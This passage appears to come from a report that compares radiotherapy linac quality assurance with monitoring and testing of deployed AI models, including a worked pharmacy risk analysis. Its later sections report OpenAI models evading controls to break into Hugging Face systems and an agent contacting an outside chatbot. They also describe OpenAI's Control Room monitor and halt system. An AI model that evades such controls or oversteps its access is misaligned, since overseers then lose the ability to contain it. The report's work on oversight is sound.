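Nine members scored the list separately. For a linac fault that delivers the wrong dose, their average scores were 5.4 for occurrence, 8.2 for severity and 7.2 for lack of detectability. The average RPN was 354, the third highest. (This exceeds 319, the product of the three averages, because the group calculated each member's RPN before averaging.) The detectability score is high because, without routine tests, little would reveal the wrong dose during a patient's treatment. The analysis therefore supported reinstating linac tests. But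 misreading a diagnostic scan (388) and grossly misdrawing the outline of a tumor or organ (366), both human errors, ranked higher. Standard physics checks would substantially lower the RPN for only a few of the top ten failures.

The next step is a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the failure. An "and" gate joins causes that must occur together, such as an error and the failure of the check that should have caught it. If one plan in 100 contains an error and the check misses one error in ten, one plan in 1,000 gets through with an error, provided the two failures are independent.

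The tree for misdrawn outlines had 156 causes. Huq and colleagues judged that training, written procedures, adequate staffing and thorough commissioning could at least partly address 133 of them. They left the other 23, mostly user errors, to a review by a second doctor. In the complete tree, human failure appeared as a cause 230 times, missing procedures 99 times, and hardware or software failure 58 times. These figures count entries in the tree and do not show how often each cause leads to an error.

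Finally, the group chose controls, starting with the failure modes in the top fifth by RPN and all others with a severity of at least 8. It also ranked types of control by strength. The strongest, such as interlocks, make the failure impossible. Automation comes next, periodic tests are in the middle, and training is the weakest because even well-trained people make mistakes. A department should therefore prefer an interlock that prevents a failure to a test that finds it later.

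The analysis can also determine how often to test. Suppose a course has N sessions, a fault changes the dose by q percent in each session it affects, and the total dose may be wrong by at most A percent. The number of faulty sessions, n, must then satisfy

n ≤ AN/q

Huq and colleagues consider a linac whose output could be wrong by 40% without triggering an interlock. If the error in the total dose must stay within 5%, a patience having 35 sessions could receive four faulty ones without exceeding the limit, so a check every four days would be enough. A course of ten sessions needs daily checks. In a course of fewer than eight sessions, a single faulty session exceeds the limit, so even a daily check may come too late.

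The example schedule from Huq and colleagues therefore allows output checks every three or four days for ordinary courses, whereas the 2009 tables require them daily. This result depends heavily on the 5% limit, which leaves no room for other errors. With a limit of 1.6%, which they call more realistic, even the 35-session course needs a daily check. They advise clinics to consult experts before dropping a conventional test because of such an analysis.

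### How the linac guidelines used the scores

In *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a*, Smith, Balter and colleagues (2017) used RPNs to decide which linac tests every clinic should run. Twenty-five physicists, with a median of 20 years' experience, treated each test in the 2009 tables as a failure mode. They estimated how often the tested quantity goes out of tolerance, how much harm would follow if nobody tested it, and whether another test or an alarm would reveal the fault. Output had the highest RPN, and the guideline calls for daily, monthly and annual output checks.

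Smith and colleagues compared their scores with those of O'Daniel, another physicist, who had used more data. O'Daniel based the occurrence scores on three years of records from three linacs and the severity scores on errors simulated in planning software. O'Daniel left out detectability, assuming that nobody would notice a fault without the test.

| Daily test | RPN from Smith and colleagues | RPN from O'Daniel |
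|---|---|---|
| Output | 132 | 180 |
| Positioning lasers | 83 | 140 |
| Field size indicator | 70 | 40 |
| Distance indicator | 41 | 60 |

Both studies ranked output first and the lasers second, and did the same for the six monthly tests that both scored. This suggests that experienced physicists can identify the most important tests without detailed records, although the studies ordered the lower-ranked tests differently. The scores mean little outside their own study. Task Group 100 gave linac faults a score of 354 partly because it assumed there were no other checks, while Smith and colleagues took other tests and alarms into account.

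The 2023 update, Guideline 8.b (Krauss and colleagues), describes two cases in which the committee departed from the scores. The beam-on indicator, which warns that radiation is on, had one of the lowest RPNs of the daily tests, but the committee kept it because many US states require one. The annual test of whether the collimator leaves return to the same position scored highly, but the committee dropped it because a monthly test already covers leaf position. The raters should have accounted for that overlap when they scored detectability, so they may have judged some tests in isolation. A provider could likewise give high scores to five tests that all check for the same weakness in a model.

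Krauss and colleagues reviewed the tests through discussion and published studies rather than repeating the scoring, because they agree with Task Group 100 that each clinic has its own risks. They still present their list as a minimum and ask clinics to think carefully before removing anything from it, so a clinic that does its own analysis will probably add tests more often than it removes them.

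### Equal numbers and unequal risks

The best-known objection to the RPN is that very different risks can have the same number. A failure with scores of 2 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 5 for detectability has an RPN of 100, and so does one with scores of 10, 2 and 5. On Task Group 100's scales, the first is a catastrophe that happens in 0.02% of treatments and goes unnoticed 2% of the time, so about four per million treatments are affected by an unnoticed catastrophe. The second is an inconvenience that goes unnoticed in at least 1,000 per million.

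The scales also have uneven steps. When the detectability score rises from 1 to 2, 20 times as many failures go unnoticed, but the RPN only doubles. A rise from 8 to 9 increases the share of unnoticed failures from 15% to 20%.

Raters also disagree. In Task Group 100's exercise, individual RPNs ranged from 2 to 720, although the members broadly agreed on which failures were the most and least hazardous. Faught and colleagues asked 2,000 physicists to score 11 treatment failures at or just beyond the usual tolerances, and the 184 who replied did not agree on the risks, according to Krauss and colleagues.

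*A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021) compares in more detail two American cancer centers that used the same type of cobalt machine. Thirteen doctors, physicists and radiation therapists from the centers scored 87 ways that whole-body irradiation could go wrong. The two centers' lists of the 20 highest risks had only six items in common, and two random lists of 20 from the 87 would share about five.

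Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the centers. For example, one measured the dose on every patient during treatment, while the other had stopped doing so. But people at the same center also disagreed. At one center, the physicists' average RPN was 81.6 and the therapists' was 9.6.

About two years later, that center's physicists scored the list again. Sixteen of their original top 20 failure modes were still in the top 20, though the RPN of one mode had fallen by 276. A group's ranking can therefore be fairly repeatable even if another group would rank the same failures differently.

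Records of real errors could settle some of these disagreements, but Huq and colleagues found few measured rates for individual steps. They cite one check by Ekaette and colleagues, who put experts' estimates into a fault tree for their clinic. The tree predicted errors in 0.4% of treatments, and the clinic's observed rate was between 0.1% and 0.7%. This agreement supports the predicted total, but mistakes in the individual estimates could have canceled out.

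### Giving severity more weight

Task Group 100 partly addresses the first objection by adding every failure mode with a severity of at least 8, so the catastrophe in the example above gets attention despite its modest RPN. Other researchers have built severity into the ranking itself.

Jessop and Fairfoul (2025), in *A Modified Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for Linear Accelerator Quality Assurance*, first ran a standard analysis of the tests for one type of linac at Peterborough City Hospital in England. Some severe failures ranked low, including faults in the backup timer and in the system that pauses the beam as the patient breathes. These failures moved up when Jessop and Fairfoul added a second severity score, for clinical consequences. They considered the new order clinically relevant, but that is again an expert judgment, so it does not independently show that the new ranking is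 better.

A more thorough change comes from the car industry, which in 2019 introduced a look-up table called action priority. It classes each failure as high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity and the least to detectability. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Task Group 100's method. Nine physicists from different cancer centers in Ontario scored 63 failure modes. The main comparison used the highest severity score, the lowest occurrence score and the average detectability score for each failure mode. Action priority selected seven failure modes, all among the 30 that the older method selected.

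Rangel and colleagues prefer action priority because it is quicker, gives clearer instructions and seemed less sensitive to differences between raters. However, it selected only three of the 19 failure modes with a severity of at least 8. It left out a wrong part installed in the linac and a mix-up between the two banks of collimator leaves, presumably because at least one physicist considered them very rare. The selection also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores. When they used the worst score any physicist gave in every category, action priority selected 38 failure modes instead of seven, while the older method selected 30 in both cases.

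The physicists found it hardest to agree on detectability, even after discussion. A new formula cannot resolve that disagreement, and detectability is the score that matters most when deciding whether to add a test.

Listing the failures may be more useful than ranking them exactly. The two centers in the study by Ahmed and colleagues disagreed about the ranking, but they introduced 11 new precautions between them after the exercise.

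### A worked example for a deployed model

Suppose an online pharmacy runs an assistant on another company's model. A router sends simple questions to a cheap model and medical ones to a stronger model. The pharmacy's software adds a system prompt. The model writes an answer or acts as an agent, using tools to manage orders and prescription records. A classifier screens each answer before the customer gets it, and an AI judge scores a daily sample. The router, prompt, model, agent, classifier and judge can each fail, which gives six failure modes. The scores below are illustrative.

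Task Group 100's occurrence scale does not suit such a system. Its lowest score covers failures in 0.01% of cases, which would be 1,000 a day for a service with 10 million daily requests. This example therefore scores occurrence by the frequency of episodes, where 1 means fewer than one a decade, 5 means about one a year, and 10 means one every day. Severity runs from no effect to deaths. Lack of detectability runs from 1, if staff would notice the failure before anyone came to harm, to 10, if they would almost certainly notice too late. The scores assume that the pharmacy monitors errors and delays but runs none of the recurring safety tests.

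*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) provides some evidence on detectability. Bajaj sorts failures of AI systems into six classes by the part at fault, and calls a failure silent if no alert went off and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Of 36 publicly documented incidents, 19 were silent. The pharmacy's scores in the last column below are judgments based on the typical detection time.

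| Class | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection | D score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0% | 2 hours | 3 |
| Integration (prompts, tools, documents) | 10 | 40% | 48 hours | 5 |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% | 72 hours | 6 |
| Model drift | 4 | 50% | 120 hours | 7 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 100% | 720 hours | 9 |

The sixth class, operational failures such as a missing alert, has only composite examples, which Bajaj assembled from company experience. Evaluation failures are silent by definition, so the 100% is not a finding. (The paper's abstract attributes this property to operational failures, but its data show it for evaluation.)

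The samples are small, and one person judged how detectable each incident was. A second engineer agreed with Bajaj on the class of all 20 incidents in a sample, but did not assess detectability. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which was not a language model. Failures that nobody noticed cannot appear in public records, so the true share of silent failures may be higher.

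With these detectability scores, the pharmacy's analysis looks like this:

| Failure mode | Class | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unannounced update weakens refusals, and the model gives dangerous dosing advice | Model drift | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |
| The agent deletes prescription records | Integration | 4 | 9 | 5 | 180 |
| The model behind the AI judge changes, and its scores hide a decline | Evaluation | 4 | 5 | 9 | 180 |
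| A software release disconnects the classifier | Safety and compliance | 3 | 9 | 6 | 162 |
| An edit to the system prompt removes the instruction to refer medical questions to a pharmacist | Integration | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |
| The router sends medical questions to the cheap model | Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 3 | 90 |

The detectability scores are based on Bajaj's small samples. The occurrence scores for the weakened refusals and the changed judge have some support from log-probability tracking by Chauvin and colleagues, which suggested 0.3 to 1.1 unannounced changes per endpoint per year. Only some of those changes would weaken refusals or alter a judge's grades, so a score of 4, which means less than one episode a year, is plausible. The other occurrence scores are guesses, though the pharmacy could replace them with counts from its own release and incident logs. All the severity scores are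 guesses, and without a dose-response curve they are the hardest to improve.

The agent and the judge both have an RPN of 180, although the agent's failure destroys records and the judge's only makes a decline harder to see. The same problem arises with 2 × 10 × 5 and 10 × 2 × 5, which both equal 100.

### How one changed guess reorders the list

Each row below changes a single score and leaves the rest of the analysis as it was.

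| Failure mode | Change | RPN | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted questions | D from 3 to 8 | 90 to 240 | Last to first |
| Agent deletes records | D from 5 to 9 | 180 to 324 | Joint second to first |
| Disconnected classifier | O from 3 to 5 | 162 to 270 | Fourth to first |
| Weakened refusals | O from 4 to 2 | 224 to 112 | First to fifth |

There is a good case for the first change. Typical infrastructure failures cause errors and delays that set off an alert within hours, but a misrouted question still gets a fluent answer from the wrong model, so an ordinary alert would not go off. For misrouting, a guess based on how the system works is probably better than a score based on four incidents of a different kind.

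The second change is also reasonable. For Task Group 100, detectability means noticing a failure in time to prevent harm, while Bajaj records how long people took to notice it at all. The pharmacy might discover the deleted records within minutes and still be unable to restore them. In the formula for treatment sessions, a deletion is a course with one session, so a daily test comes too late.

Smaller scoring errors can also change the ranking. If each of the three scores for weakened refusals could be wrong by one point, the RPN could be anywhere from 126 to 360. That range includes the original RPN of every other failure mode except misrouting. The pharmacy should therefore not rely on small differences in rank. It could rank the failure modes using several plausible sets of scores and give priority to any that rank near the top in at least one set.

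Task Group 100's severity rule is more stable. The weakened refusals, the agent and the classifier all have a severity of at least 8, so they need attention whatever their other scores. The rule still depends on guesses about severity. If the pharmacists thought that losing the referral instruction could seriously injure someone, the system prompt would need attention too.

Bajaj proposes weighing severity differently, with a failure budget that limits the weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5. For the most sensitive uses, such as deciding which patients need care first, the limit is 1. At 100,000 requests a month, such a service could have 33 critical failures and stay within budget. A pharmacy would need a separate and much lower limit for failures that could kill someone.

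### From the ranking to the tests

A fault tree shows how the pharmacy's failures combine. Dangerous dosing advice reaches a customer only if the model produces it and the classifier misses it, so an "and" gate joins these two failures. An update, a damaged prompt or a misrouted question might cause the model to produce such advice, so an "or" gate joins these causes. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in answer to one medical question in 1,000 and the classifier misses one such answer in 50. If the two failures are independent, dangerous advice reaches a customer once in 50,000 medical questions. Disconnecting the classifier makes this 50 times more common, even if the model has not changed. Independence is doubtful, because an unusual language or wording could cause both failures.

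To choose tests for each risk, the pharmacy could draw on Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. Zhou pairs six categories of risk with types of test:

- For factual errors, experts write questions with reference answers.
- For harmful or out-of-scope advice, testers send requests that the system should refuse or redirect.
- For privacy, they plant invented personal details in the data and try to make the system reveal them.
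- For bias, they send pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as age or gender.
- For instability, they keep a fixed set of important cases and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the way the system retrieves documents changes.
- For deliberate misuse, they search for new attacks and add the successful ones to the fixed set.

Zhou gives no numerical risk scores but recommends starting with the behavior that could do the most harm. The framework draws on published research and experience with one product, an assistant for clinical research software, so its value in other settings is less certain. It still fits the pharmacy's main risks well. Requests for dosing advice belong among those the system should refuse or redirect, and the fixed set should include past failures of the router or classifier.

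Task Group 100's order of controls suggests preventing a failure where possible and testing for what remains:

| Failure mode | Prevention | Recurring test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened refusals | Pin a snapshot | Requests the model must refuse, daily and after every change |
| Agent deletes records | Remove its permission to delete | Attempt a deletion on a test copy after every change to the tools |
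| Judge changes | Run a fixed open-weight judge | Regrade stored answers |
| Disconnected classifier | Block all answers if the classifier does not respond | Requests the classifier must block, daily |
| Altered system prompt | Require a second person to approve edits | Automatic comparison with the approved text, daily |
| Misrouted questions | Use the stronger model whenever the router is unsure | Medical questions at busy times, with a check of which model answered |

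The pharmacy can then score the failures again with the controls in place. A daily classifier test might lower that failure's detectability score from 6 to 2 and its RPN from 162 to 54, but it would not make the failure rarer or less severe. Removing the agent's permission to delete might lower the deletion failure's occurrence score from 4 to 1 and its RPN from 180 to 45, a reduction that no daily test could achieve.

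The pharmacy can run all the automatic tests on the schedule described earlier, regardless of rank. The ranking matters more for scarce resources, such as the time pharmacists spend reading answers. That time should go first to dosing advice, where a mistake could injure someone and an automatic grader might miss it. Huq and colleagues recommend revising the analysis as incidents and near misses come in, partly because a failure nobody has listed has no score.

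## Who runs the checks, who can stop the service, and what rules require

The pharmacy in the worked example now has a list of tests, but nobody has the job of reading the results or the authority to switch off the assistant. Radiotherapy departments assign both responsibilities in advance.

### One responsible person

Physicists, dosimetrists (who plan treatments), therapists and engineers share the work of checking a linac, but Klein and colleagues recommend making one person, the medical physicist, responsible for the whole program. Otherwise a test could lapse because each profession assumed another was running it.

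A hospital committee, not the physicist alone, decides how large a departure from baseline calls for a scheduled repair and how large a one calls for an immediate stop. Everyone involved knows these action levels in advance, so a therapist who finds a broken door interlock at 7:30 in the morning can stop treatment without first finding a manager willing to cancel appointments.

The duty operator in the illustrative schedule would need a similar written rule. The operator would also need to know whom to call, because several companies may each control part of an AI service. If the refusal check fails on a Saturday night, the pharmacy can protect its own customers at once by turning off its assistant or switching to another model. It cannot repair the model, and only the provider can protect other businesses' customers. A host can withdraw its own endpoint, but the same model may stay available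 elsewhere. The developer can retire a snapshot from its own service but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

The person in charge of the checks should also be independent of the team whose targets depend on keeping the service running. A medical physicist has a similar conflict of interest, because the hospital is their employer. Outside audits are one way to limit it.

### Phantoms by mail

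The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) in Houston runs the best-known of these audits, which checks hospitals that take part in US cancer trials. IROC mails the hospital a phantom shaped like part of a patient. The head-and-neck version contains two imitation tumors and an imitation organ to protect from radiation, with small dosimeters and film inside. The hospital scans the phantom, plans a treatment, irradiates it as it would a patient and mails it back. IROC then compares the dose the phantom received with the planned dose.

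Molineu and colleagues (2013), in *Credentialing results from IMRT irradiations of an anthropomorphic head and neck phantom*, analyzed 1,139 of these tests, done at 763 institutions between 2001 and 2011. A test passed if the dose in the tumors was within 7% of the plan and the edge of the high-dose region was within 4 mm of its planned position. Of the 1,139 tests, 210 (18%) failed, 189 of them on dose and the other 21 on position alone. If the dose limit had been 5%, only 69% of the tests would have met it.

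The causes included incorrect data in the planning software, inexact beam models, and faults in hardware and software. Kerns and colleagues (2017) recalculated 259 phantom treatments with an independent system and found considerable errors in the hospital's dose calculation in 17% of them, including 13 of the 19 that failed. A morning output check cannot find these errors because it does not test the planning software. Hospitals also test individual treatment plans before use, but Kry and colleagues (2014) found that these checks did not reliably predict which phantom treatments would fail.

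The failure rates come from hospitals that wanted to join trials and knew they were being tested, so they may understate errors in routine treatment. Many of the tests were also done when the technique was new.

In an equivalent audit of a model, auditors would send unpublished tasks through the route that customers use and compare the results with the provider's published safety results, as radiotherapy auditors compare the measured dose with the planned dose. Giving the same tasks to several providers could also reveal faults they share, as the phantoms did for particular combinations of linac and planning software.

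### What OpenAI can stop within 35 seconds

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its requirements and described them on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

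During research, OpenAI can halt a model through a central system that it describes in *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under test. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
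3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If not, it refuses.

The model's output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. A linac's door interlock follows the same principle, since a fault in the interlock should leave the beam off.

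The 35-second limit applies to training, evaluation, data processing and other research on OpenAI's most capable models, which it calls frontier models. It does not apply to ChatGPT or the API that businesses use. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralized system with its own arrangements for withdrawing a model and handling emergencies.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job, which can take much longer. On September 20, an agent working on a training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. If staff spent most of that time working out what had happened,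 a faster switch would have saved little time.

With scheduled tests, most of the delay also comes from detecting the fault. A daily test finds a fault 12 hours after it starts, on average. If the operator then needs ten minutes to stop the service, reducing this to 35 seconds shortens the total exposure by only about 1%. More frequent tests and a clear rule for when to stop would help more.

Under OpenAI's rules, committees and executives make the larger decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with AI laws, makes one OpenAI company responsible for California's rules and another, in Ireland, responsible for the EU's. A duty operator with a failed test needs the name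 of a person as well as the legally responsible company.

### What developers do after release

OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring how a model is used after its public release. AI agents and human reviewers search for accounts involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or attempts to copy the model, and for misbehavior by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞. Monitoring can reveal new attacks that no fixed panel contains, but it detects a weakened refusal only after someone has made the harmful request. A panel may detect the weakness before then.

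OpenAI's published rules put less emphasis on repeated testing. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Without fixed dates, such tests would miss faults that nobody suspects. OpenAI may test more often than it promises, but a customer cannot rely on tests it has not committed to run.

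Anthropic and Google DeepMind have at times scheduled their evaluations partly by time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its evaluations for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies. The evaluations tested for new dangerous abilities, so they would not necessarily have shown that a safeguard had stopped working. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

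Developers publish most of their safety results when they release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing what the company finds at other times, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Incident reports are useful, but unlike a linac's records, they do not show how many tests were passed or how a measurement, such as a model's refusal rate, changed from month to month.

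### The gaps in NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) examines how organizations monitor AI after release. For the report, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

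Rao and colleagues sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service remains consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent and useful to people.
- **Security:** whether it resists attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and policies.
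- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects on people are good.

Most constancy tests would fall under functionality, though a test of harmful requests also concerns security. The next table lists the parts of the radiotherapy template alongside the problems that Rao and colleagues recorded and the open questions in NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

| Part of the template | Radiotherapy | Deployed AI |
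|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Measurements from commissioning | Participants asked whether anyone had established one |
| Tolerance | Published for each test | Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction |
| Schedule | Daily, monthly and annual | The right interval is an open question |
| Response | Three action levels | Participants were unclear what to do about an anomaly |
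| Staff | A qualified medical physicist in charge | Organizations struggle to hire and train experts |
| Outside check | Mailed phantoms and independent calibration | How monitoring relates to auditing is an open question |

The findings are opinions and excerpts from papers, so they do not show how many companies lack a baseline or a response plan. Participants may also have been more likely to mention problems than working arrangements. Even so, every part of the template appears among the unsolved problems, which suggests that AI has no accepted equivalent of the linac tables.

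Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live requests are often late, expensive or unavailable. A fixed panel eases this problem because experts can label its requests once and reuse the labels at every test. But participants also pointed out that useful measures differ between uses, so a standard panel would need extra questions for each application, such as dosing questions for the pharmacy.

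### What the EU Code ties to dates and events

The European Union comes closest to requiring a schedule. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains these duties after release:

| Date or event | What the developer must do |
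|---|---|
| Trigger points that the developer sets in advance, such as a date or a change in user access | Run lighter evaluations, which can be automated |
| Throughout the model's time on the market | Monitor it, and give independent evaluators adequate free access |
| Reason to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Carry out a full risk assessment and update the Model Report |
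| A deliberate change that calls for such an update | Finish the assessment and update before releasing the change |
| Every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Send the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| Every 12 months | Review the company's safety framework |
| A serious incident | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

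The Model Report describes the model, its risks and the developer's reasons for considering them acceptable. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

None of these duties amounts to a constancy test. The Code does not set a number of probes, a tolerance for refusal rates or a minimum frequency for the lighter evaluations, so one developer could choose yearly trigger points and another daily ones.

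The six-month rule also has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, no update is necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception depends on knowing that capabilities have not materially changed, and constancy tests could supply part of the evidence. However, a model can stop refusing some requests without becoming more capable. The developer would then have to recognize that the original case for accepting the risks had weakened, which also requires measurement.

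The Code is voluntary. Developers who do not follow it must comply with the AI Act by other means and explain to the AI Office how they do so, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. For newer models, the duties already apply, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

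### Who should do the testing

The developer has the best access. It can read log probabilities, test every route and reasoning setting, check the model with and without its classifiers, and fix what it finds. A panel of 400 daily probes adds only 0.004% to the traffic of a service with 10 million requests a day. Continuous monitoring takes much more computing. OpenAI puts its monitoring at about 20% of the computing used by the activity it monitors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That system does far more than a daily panel would, because it reads the model's reasoning during training, evaluation and some uses.

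The argument against letting developers run their own tests is that they can lose money and customers if a model fails. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned competitive pressure, and one asked how anyone could trust internal compliance checks when so many compliance failures occur. Developers sometimes stop at their own expense. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. But both decisions concerned models not yet in public use. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on would be harder and would itself harm some of them.

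A customer has a stronger interest in finding faults in its own service, and it can test the complete system, including the prompts, tools and filters it has added. It can also stop using the model without anyone's permission. But it sees only what the API returns, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers they scored may discourage outside tests. If 1,000 businesses each ran the short panel daily, they would send 400,000 probes a day and duplicate much of one another's work. A shared panel run by an industry group would cost each of them less and leave them free to work on questions specific to their service.

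An independent body can compare providers and has less reason to overlook a failure. How much access it needs depends on the question. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. A constancy test needs much less access, since the tester only compares answers with earlier ones. Rao and colleagues also note that activity logs used in audits may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share. A constancy test avoids this problem because its fixed panel contains no customer conversations.

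Independence also depends on who pays the tester and who grants access. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next contract has a reason to soften its findings. The EU Code requires independent outside evaluations, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry on the Code, lists two exemptions. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to another that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Standards for evaluators could help developers find qualified ones. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

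These strengths suggest a division of work much like radiotherapy's. The developer would run the daily and monthly panels and have the authority to stop the model. Each customer would test its own additions and have a fallback ready. An outside auditor would test the complete service at least once a year with secret questions, sending some through ordinary customer accounts so that the provider cannot easily give the auditor special treatment. The auditor should also receive the developer's internal results, including failed tests, and compare them with its own.

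The outside body would need a way to attach consequences to a failed test. IROC cannot switch off a hospital's linac, but a hospital that fails a phantom test required for a trial cannot use the tested technique in that trial until it passes. Large customers could similarly make passing an audit a condition of their contracts. The European Commission's enforcement powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, so it could ask for a developer's test records and act on the results.

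## Constancy testing of AI software already used in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments themselves now depend on AI, and some have begun to check it much as they check their linacs. They use it mainly to outline the organs on a patient's scan, which is called segmentation or contouring. The planning software uses these outlines to limit the dose to healthy organs, so if an outline leaves out part of the spinal cord, the plan may not protect that part.

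The UK's Royal College of Radiologists reports that 81% of cancer centres used AI for at least one purpose in 2025, up from 63% in 2024, most commonly for treatment planning. In the United States, ASTROnews, the magazine of the American Society for Radiation Oncology, published a statement in spring 2026 that its readers were almost certainly using AI already, whether or not they called it that.

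### Checking each patient and checking the model

The review *Quality Assurance for AI-Based Applications in Radiation Therapy* (Claessens, Seller Oria and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes case-specific checks from routine ones. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* (De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2024) describes how each works. In a case-specific check, a clinician goes through one patient's scan slice by slice and corrects the outlines. A routine check is a constancy test, in which the department periodically runs the model on a reference set of scans to check whether it still performs as well as before.

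According to *Paper Summary*, a researcher's online notes on the review, a department that finds too many failures in individual cases should run the routine test on the model. If the model does badly, the department may need to commission it again.

Clinicians who check every case can still miss a gradual decline in the software's performance. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) warns of review fatigue, in which people get used to an error as it becomes more common and stop reporting it. It recommends commissioning the software on at least 20 local cases per treatment protocol, then retesting it on a library of local scans at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system. A scanner upgrade can alter the images, and staff may not consider the effect on the AI software. The guidance also notes that the same model may perform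 differently on new hardware. Anthropic's customers experienced this in 2025.

De Biase and colleagues recommend adding new cases to the reference set regularly so that it continues to reflect the patients a department treats. New cases can shift the average score even if the software has not changed, so a department that adds them should also report the score on the original cases alone.

### A software upgrade in Houston

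*Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine check after a software upgrade at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital had commissioned the outlining models in RayStation, RaySearch's planning program, in November 2022. When it upgraded from version 11B to 2024A in June 2025, the researchers ran the new version on the same scans they had used for commissioning. These came from 18 head-and-neck patients, 18 chest patients, 18 men with pelvic scans and 21 breast patients. The researchers compared the new outlines with those that doctors had approved for treatment.

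The main score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the volumes inside the two outlines, and |A ∩ B| is the volume they share. If each outline encloses 100 cubic centimeters and they share 90, the score is 0.9. Identical outlines score 1. The researchers also measured the distances between the outlines' surfaces.

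Most head-and-neck scores barely moved:

| Structure | Dice, version 11B | Dice, version 2024A | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Left parotid gland | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Left submandibular gland | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Jawbone | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Right eye | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Right cochlea (inner ear) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

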